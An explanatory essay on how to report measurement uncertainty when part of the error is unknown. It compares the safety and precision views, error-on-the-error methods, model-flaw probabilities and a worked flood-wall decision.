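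## How should an estimate be reported when part of its error is unknown?

Scientists should normally report a realistic uncertainty for the errors they have identified, and state separately any allowance for errors they may have missed. They disagree about how large that allowance should be and whether it should be a number, and the answer depends largely on how the estimate will be used.

### Safety or precision?

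The scientists who compile recommended values of physical constants have argued for decades about how wide to make their error bars, because later measurements have often fallen outside them. Some favour safety and want error bars wide enough to contain the true value even if someone has missed an error. Others favour precision and want error bars based only on the best measurements and known errors.

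Grégis describes a clash between the two sides at a 1970 conference in the United States. When two measurements of a constant disagreed, compilers usually kept the one they trusted more and dropped the other. The astrophysicist Peter Bender objected that the final uncertainty then didn't account for the possibility that they had kept the wrong one. He proposed assigning a probability to each possible explanation: the first result is wrong, the second is wrong, or both error bars are too small.

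For example, suppose one laboratory reports 100 ± 1 and another reports 106 ± 1. If a compiler drops the second result, the published value is 100 ± 1. A compiler who follows Bender might instead give each laboratory a 40 percent chance of being right, and give 20 percent to the third explanation, in which the value is 103 ± 3. The combined estimate is then 103, with a variance of 0.4 × (1 + 9) + 0.4 × (1 + 9) + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The standard deviation is about 3.1, so the compiler would report 103 ± 3.1.

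Barry Taylor, one of the compilers, called widening the error bars "an admission of defeat". He thought the recommended values were the least important result of the work, and that exposing inconsistencies between experiments and theories mattered more. If a third laboratory gets 106 ± 1, its result is 4.2 standard uncertainties from 100 ± 1, so someone will probably look for a fault, but only 0.9 from 103 ± 3.1, which gives nobody a reason to look.

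Compilers sometimes keep the wrong result. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, report that they did so in 1965 for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Taylor still thought the precise but wrong value had been more useful than an average with a wide error bar.

Grégis largely accepts this argument for research, where later scientists can correct a mistake. But someone testing whether drinking water is toxic has to act on the current result.

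The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), recommends reporting a realistic uncertainty rather than a "safe" one. Understating uncertainty can lead people to trust a result too much, sometimes with disastrous consequences, while overstating it may lead them to buy better instruments than they need or throw away good products. Safety margins also accumulate when scientists build on each other's results. If one laboratory doubles its uncertainty to be safe, and a second uses the result and doubles the total, the original uncertainty has quadrupled and a later reader may not know why.

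JCGM allows people to widen an interval by multiplying a realistic uncertainty by a safety factor, provided they state the factor so that others can remove it. They can also include a suspected but unmeasured offset by giving it a probability distribution, as in the earlier example of bathroom scale B.

This does not help with an offset that nobody suspects. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They put the random uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty at 7.4, for a total of 10.1, so the result was six standard uncertainties from the speed of light. As Bokulich and Parker recount, almost no physicists believed it, and the team later found a badly connected optical fibre and a drifting clock.

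Doubling OPERA's error bar for safety would still have left a gap of three standard uncertainties between the measured neutrino speed and the speed of light. The physicists who doubted the result relied on their confidence in relativity, which was not part of the error calculation. Grégis therefore suggests reading a measurement uncertainty as a description of what a person should believe if no unknown error remained.

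### Letting disagreement widen the error bars

Physicists have a rule of thumb for widening error bars only when results conflict. Mishima and Oda (2025), in *Implementing Errors on Errors*, describe how the Particle Data Group, which publishes averages of particle-physics measurements, multiplies the uncertainty of an average by

S = √(χ² / (N − 1)), or 1 if that is larger

Here N is the number of results. Dividing each result's distance from the average by its uncertainty, squaring each quotient, and adding up the squares gives χ². The results 100 ± 1 and 106 ± 1 have an average of 103 ± 0.71 and a χ² of 9 + 9 = 18. S is therefore 4.2, and the average becomes 103 ± 3.0, almost the same as under Bender's proposal.

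The rule does nothing when results agree. The four measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 have an S of 1 and a weighted average of 299,773 ± 4.6 km/s, which is 19 km/s too low.

Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, offers a more careful method, which gives each systematic uncertainty an uncertainty of its own, called the error on the error. Physicists often have to guess the size of a systematic uncertainty, and Cowan notes that reasonable guesses may differ by 50 percent or even a factor of two. If a physicist states a systematic uncertainty of 10 units but thinks that figure could easily be off by 2, the error on the error, r, is 2/10, or 0.2.

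In an ordinary fit, a measurement with a bias of d times its stated systematic uncertainty adds a penalty of d². Cowan's method replaces this with

(1 + 1/(2r²)) × ln(1 + 2r²d²)

With r = 0.2, the penalty for d = 1 rises only from 1 to 1.04, but the penalty for d = 5 falls from 25 to 14.8. The fit can therefore assign a large bias to one measurement instead of moving the average towards that measurement.

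This amounts to replacing the bell curve for each bias with a Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails. The table shows the chance that a bias is more than two or five times its stated uncertainty.

| Error on the error | More than 2 times | More than 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| None (bell curve) | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 18% | 3.8% |

The last row is fairly close to what Bailey found in particle physics, where 16 percent of pairs of results disagreed by more than two standard uncertainties and 2.4 percent by more than five.

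Cowan illustrates the method with five measurements, each with a random and a systematic uncertainty of 1. In one case all five are close to 10, and in the other the middle one is 20. The table compares the averages. The row for the Particle Data Group's rule assumes that the ordinary measurements are exactly 10.

| Method | All near 10 | One at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10.00 ± 0.63 | 12.00 ± 0.63 |
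| Systematic uncertainties widened by 20% | 10.00 ± 0.70 | 12.00 ± 0.70 |
| Particle Data Group's rule | 10.00 ± 0.63 | 12.00 ± 2.00 |
| 20% error on the error | 10.00 ± 0.65 | 10.75 ± 0.78 |

Widening every error bar by the same factor makes the result less precise in both cases and doesn't reduce the outlier's effect. Cowan's method reduces that effect and widens the interval mainly when the measurements conflict. But it gives less weight to measurements that disagree with the majority, so it would make the estimate worse if the measurement of 20 were the only correct one.

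The method can even narrow the interval when measurements agree better than expected, as the speed-of-light results did. Someone must also choose r. Cowan expects the people who assigned the systematic uncertainties to do this, and warns against adopting the method only after seeing a poor fit. Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Uncertain systematics*, also suggest trying a range of values to see how much the result depends on r.

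Mishima and Oda show that Cowan's method has the same mathematical structure as an earlier Bayesian one by Giulio D'Agostini. Whether a method is Bayesian therefore matters less than how much people distrust the stated uncertainties. D'Agostini recommends very sceptical settings, in which the ratio of the true uncertainty to the stated one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

### Allowing for methods that are completely wrong

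Cowan's method starts from errors that someone has already listed. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods that try to allow for errors nobody has anticipated. Both need several independent ways of measuring the same quantity, and use the disagreement between the results to estimate how unreliable the measurements are.

The first method, published by William Press in 1996, assumes that each measurement is either right, with its stated uncertainty, or completely wrong and therefore uninformative. The second, by Bernal and Peacock (2018), assumes that every measurement is informative but may have an unknown shift and a misjudged error bar.

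A simplified version of Press's method can be applied to a quantity that could be anywhere from −10 to 10, with two measurements of −1 ± 0.5 and +1 ± 0.5. Combining them in the ordinary way gives 0 ± 0.35, so the chance that the true value is more than 3 units from zero is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Suppose each measurement has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one is equally likely to land anywhere in the range. Two correct measurements would rarely be this far apart, so the probability that both are right falls from 25 to 6 percent. The probability is 62 percent that exactly one is right and 31 percent that both are wrong. If both are wrong, the true value could be anywhere in the range, 70 percent of which is more than 3 units from zero. The chance that the true value is that far from zero is therefore about 0.31 × 0.7, or 22 percent.

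In three scientific case studies, Hatfield found that the two methods usually made the main uncertainty about twice as large as an ordinary combination did, and made extreme values many orders of magnitude more probable. The two methods' estimates of these small probabilities typically differed by a factor of about ten. Hatfield reports that Press's 1996 estimate of how fast the universe is expanding has turned out to be accurate, which is some evidence that the approach works.

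The weakest assumption is that the measurements are independent. If both measurements in the example had been exactly 0, the probability that both were right would have risen to 79 percent, even if they agreed only because of a shared error. Hatfield acknowledges that correlated errors would make the methods' results misleading, and leaves the meaning of "independent" slightly vague. Bernal and Peacock's method also cannot be used with a single measurement unless someone supplies the missing information by judgement.

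Hatfield recommends these methods, which give wider error bars, for decisions in which a rare, extreme outcome would be very harmful, such as whether to launch a crewed spacecraft. Scientists looking for faults in their theories should still compare the ordinary error bars.

### Mixing in the chance that the model is wrong

Often there is no second method to compare a model with. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider experts who calculate a tiny probability of a catastrophe. The calculation gives the right probability only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument may have a flaw in its theory, model or arithmetic.

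Write m for the model's probability of the event, f for the chance that the model is seriously flawed, and w for the probability of the event if it is. Then

total probability = (1 − f) × m + f × w

Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a billion (m = 10⁻⁹), there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed (f = 10⁻³), and the event would then have a 1 percent chance (w = 10⁻²). The total is

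0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁵

This total is 10,000 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A better model that gave 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹ would barely change the total. A flaw can also make a model overstate a risk, but correcting it could lower the total by at most 10⁻⁹, because a probability cannot be negative.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, as their test case and concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same argument to how courts should treat risky experiments, and quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With w at 1 percent, a total that low would require the chance of a flaw to be below 10⁻³⁸, and no human calculation is that reliable.

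The values of f and w are hard to find. Reviewers can estimate f from the record of similar calculations. If they had checked 3,000 comparable models and found no serious flaw in any of them, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious flaws was below one in a thousand. Few fields have such a record, and it would omit any flaws the reviewers missed. A careful independent check that finds no serious flaw also lowers f. If the check would find 90 percent of such flaws, f falls from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁴.

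People need to estimate w without relying on the model. For familiar events, they can use past frequencies. Engineers might calculate a one in a million chance that a new dam will fail when its reservoir first fills. If their analysis is worthless, the historical rate of about 1 in 300 is a reasonable substitute. With a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, the total chance of failure is 0.01/300 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.000034, or 34 times the engineers' figure. Even this may be too low if engineers are more likely to make mistakes on unusual and dangerous sites.

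An event that has never happened has no such rate, so w is mostly a judgement, and the total depends heavily on it. If w in the first example were one in a million instead of 1 percent, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the model's figure. *Reflective Altruism's Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to a similar practice in debates about high stakes, where people give an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1 percent without much new evidence. It argues that such numbers need extensive support.

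That objection applies to the 10⁻² in the example, which is only an illustration. The 10⁻⁹ is still unjustified, because ignoring the second term requires an argument that f × w is also tiny. An honest modeller would report the model's figure, the assumed values of f and w with the reasons for them, and the total for several other values. If nobody can defend any particular values, the modeller can still explain that the model does not support a probability as low as one in a billion.

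### When a number is unnecessary

Bokulich and Parker argue that people should judge an uncertainty estimate by whether it is adequate for its purpose. Suppose researchers want to know whether more than 9 inches of rain fell in a month, and they know that their gauge's largest error by far comes from wind blowing rain past it. If the gauge shows 12 inches and the uncertainty from wind is half an inch, they can answer yes without calculating the smaller uncertainties. If it shows 9.2 inches, they need a much more complete list of uncertainties.

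This approach also settles part of the dispute over whether to favor safety or precision. Narrow error bars are often better for researchers looking for new physics, and wide ones are often better for officials who would do great harm by underestimating a danger. Bokulich and Parker conclude that neither policy is right in general. They also think people can sometimes tell that an unknown error is likely, for instance because a result contradicts well-established theory, and can estimate its size from past failures or disagreement between methods.

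But people may not know whether an estimate is adequate. If a leaking gutter had added 4 inches to the gauge, the answer of yes would be wrong, and the researchers could not discover this from their reasoning about wind. They could report that their conclusion holds unless something they have missed added at least 3 inches. They would not need to give a probability for the unknown error, and a reader who knows about the gutter could check whether it added that much.

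Beauchemin and Staley argue that investigating possible errors is valuable even if it never produces a number. For example, Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in 1849 by sending a beam between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a distant mirror and back. He published no uncertainty, but he repeated the measurement 28 times and got consistent results when he varied the conditions, including the size of the opening and the distance to the mirror. His method also avoided the astronomical assumptions behind earlier values.

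In 1728, James Bradley calculated the speed of light from small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars. He estimated that the positions were uncertain by 2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but did not calculate the resulting uncertainty in the speed of light. He did check that stars of different brightness gave the same speed, and that treating the Earth's orbit as a circle made no noticeable difference.

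Other scientists could learn more from these investigations than from a bare "± 5 percent" about which errors the experimenters had considered and where the results might fail. But Beauchemin and Staley concede that numbers allow finer distinctions, for example when scientists use a result to choose between theories. They find it hard to imagine that metrologists would have fixed the speed of light by definition without a long series of measurements with shrinking uncertainties. A thorough investigator can also miss an error, as Cornu did in his 75 pages on the subject.

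### How the choice changes a decision

A town is deciding whether to raise its flood wall, which is 4.0 metres high. A river model predicts that the highest water level over the next 50 years will be 3.0 metres, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 metres. Raising the wall would cost £1 million and remove the risk. A flood over the present wall would cost £100 million, so if the town cares only about average cost, it should raise the wall when the chance of such a flood is above 1 percent.

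The table shows the answers that different treatments of the same prediction give. The last two rows use an assumed 10 percent chance that the river would overtop the wall if the model were seriously flawed, perhaps based on how often rivers have overtopped walls in similar towns.

| Treatment of unknown error | Chance of a flood | Average loss | Raise the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00003% | £29 | No |
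| Error bar doubled | 0.6% | £620,000 | No |
| Error bar tripled | 4.8% | £4.8 million | Yes |
| 20% error on the error | 0.01% | £14,000 | No |
| 50% error on the error | 1.9% | £1.9 million | Yes |
| 5% chance that the model is flawed | 0.5% | £500,000 | No |
| 20% chance that the model is flawed | 2% | £2 million | Yes |

Each method can produce either decision, depending on a number that the river model does not supply. The methods differ in how easily people can discuss that number. It is hard to justify making an error bar three times as wide instead of twice. With the last method, the town should raise the wall if the chance of a serious flaw is above 10 percent, and engineers can compare that threshold with how similar models have performed.

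Once we know what the estimate is for, we can ask instead whether anything missing from the model could add a metre of water. An engineer who inspects the river might notice that fallen trees could block a bridge just downstream and raise the level by more than a metre. It may be impossible to say how likely this is, but the town could clear the trees every autumn for much less than £1 million, an option that does not appear in the table.

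The scientists who maintain the river model should still publish 3.0 ± 0.2 metres. If the water reaches 3.6 metres in the first few years, it will be three standard uncertainties above the prediction, and they will have good reason to look for a fault. With an error bar of 0.6 metres, the same flood would look unremarkable.
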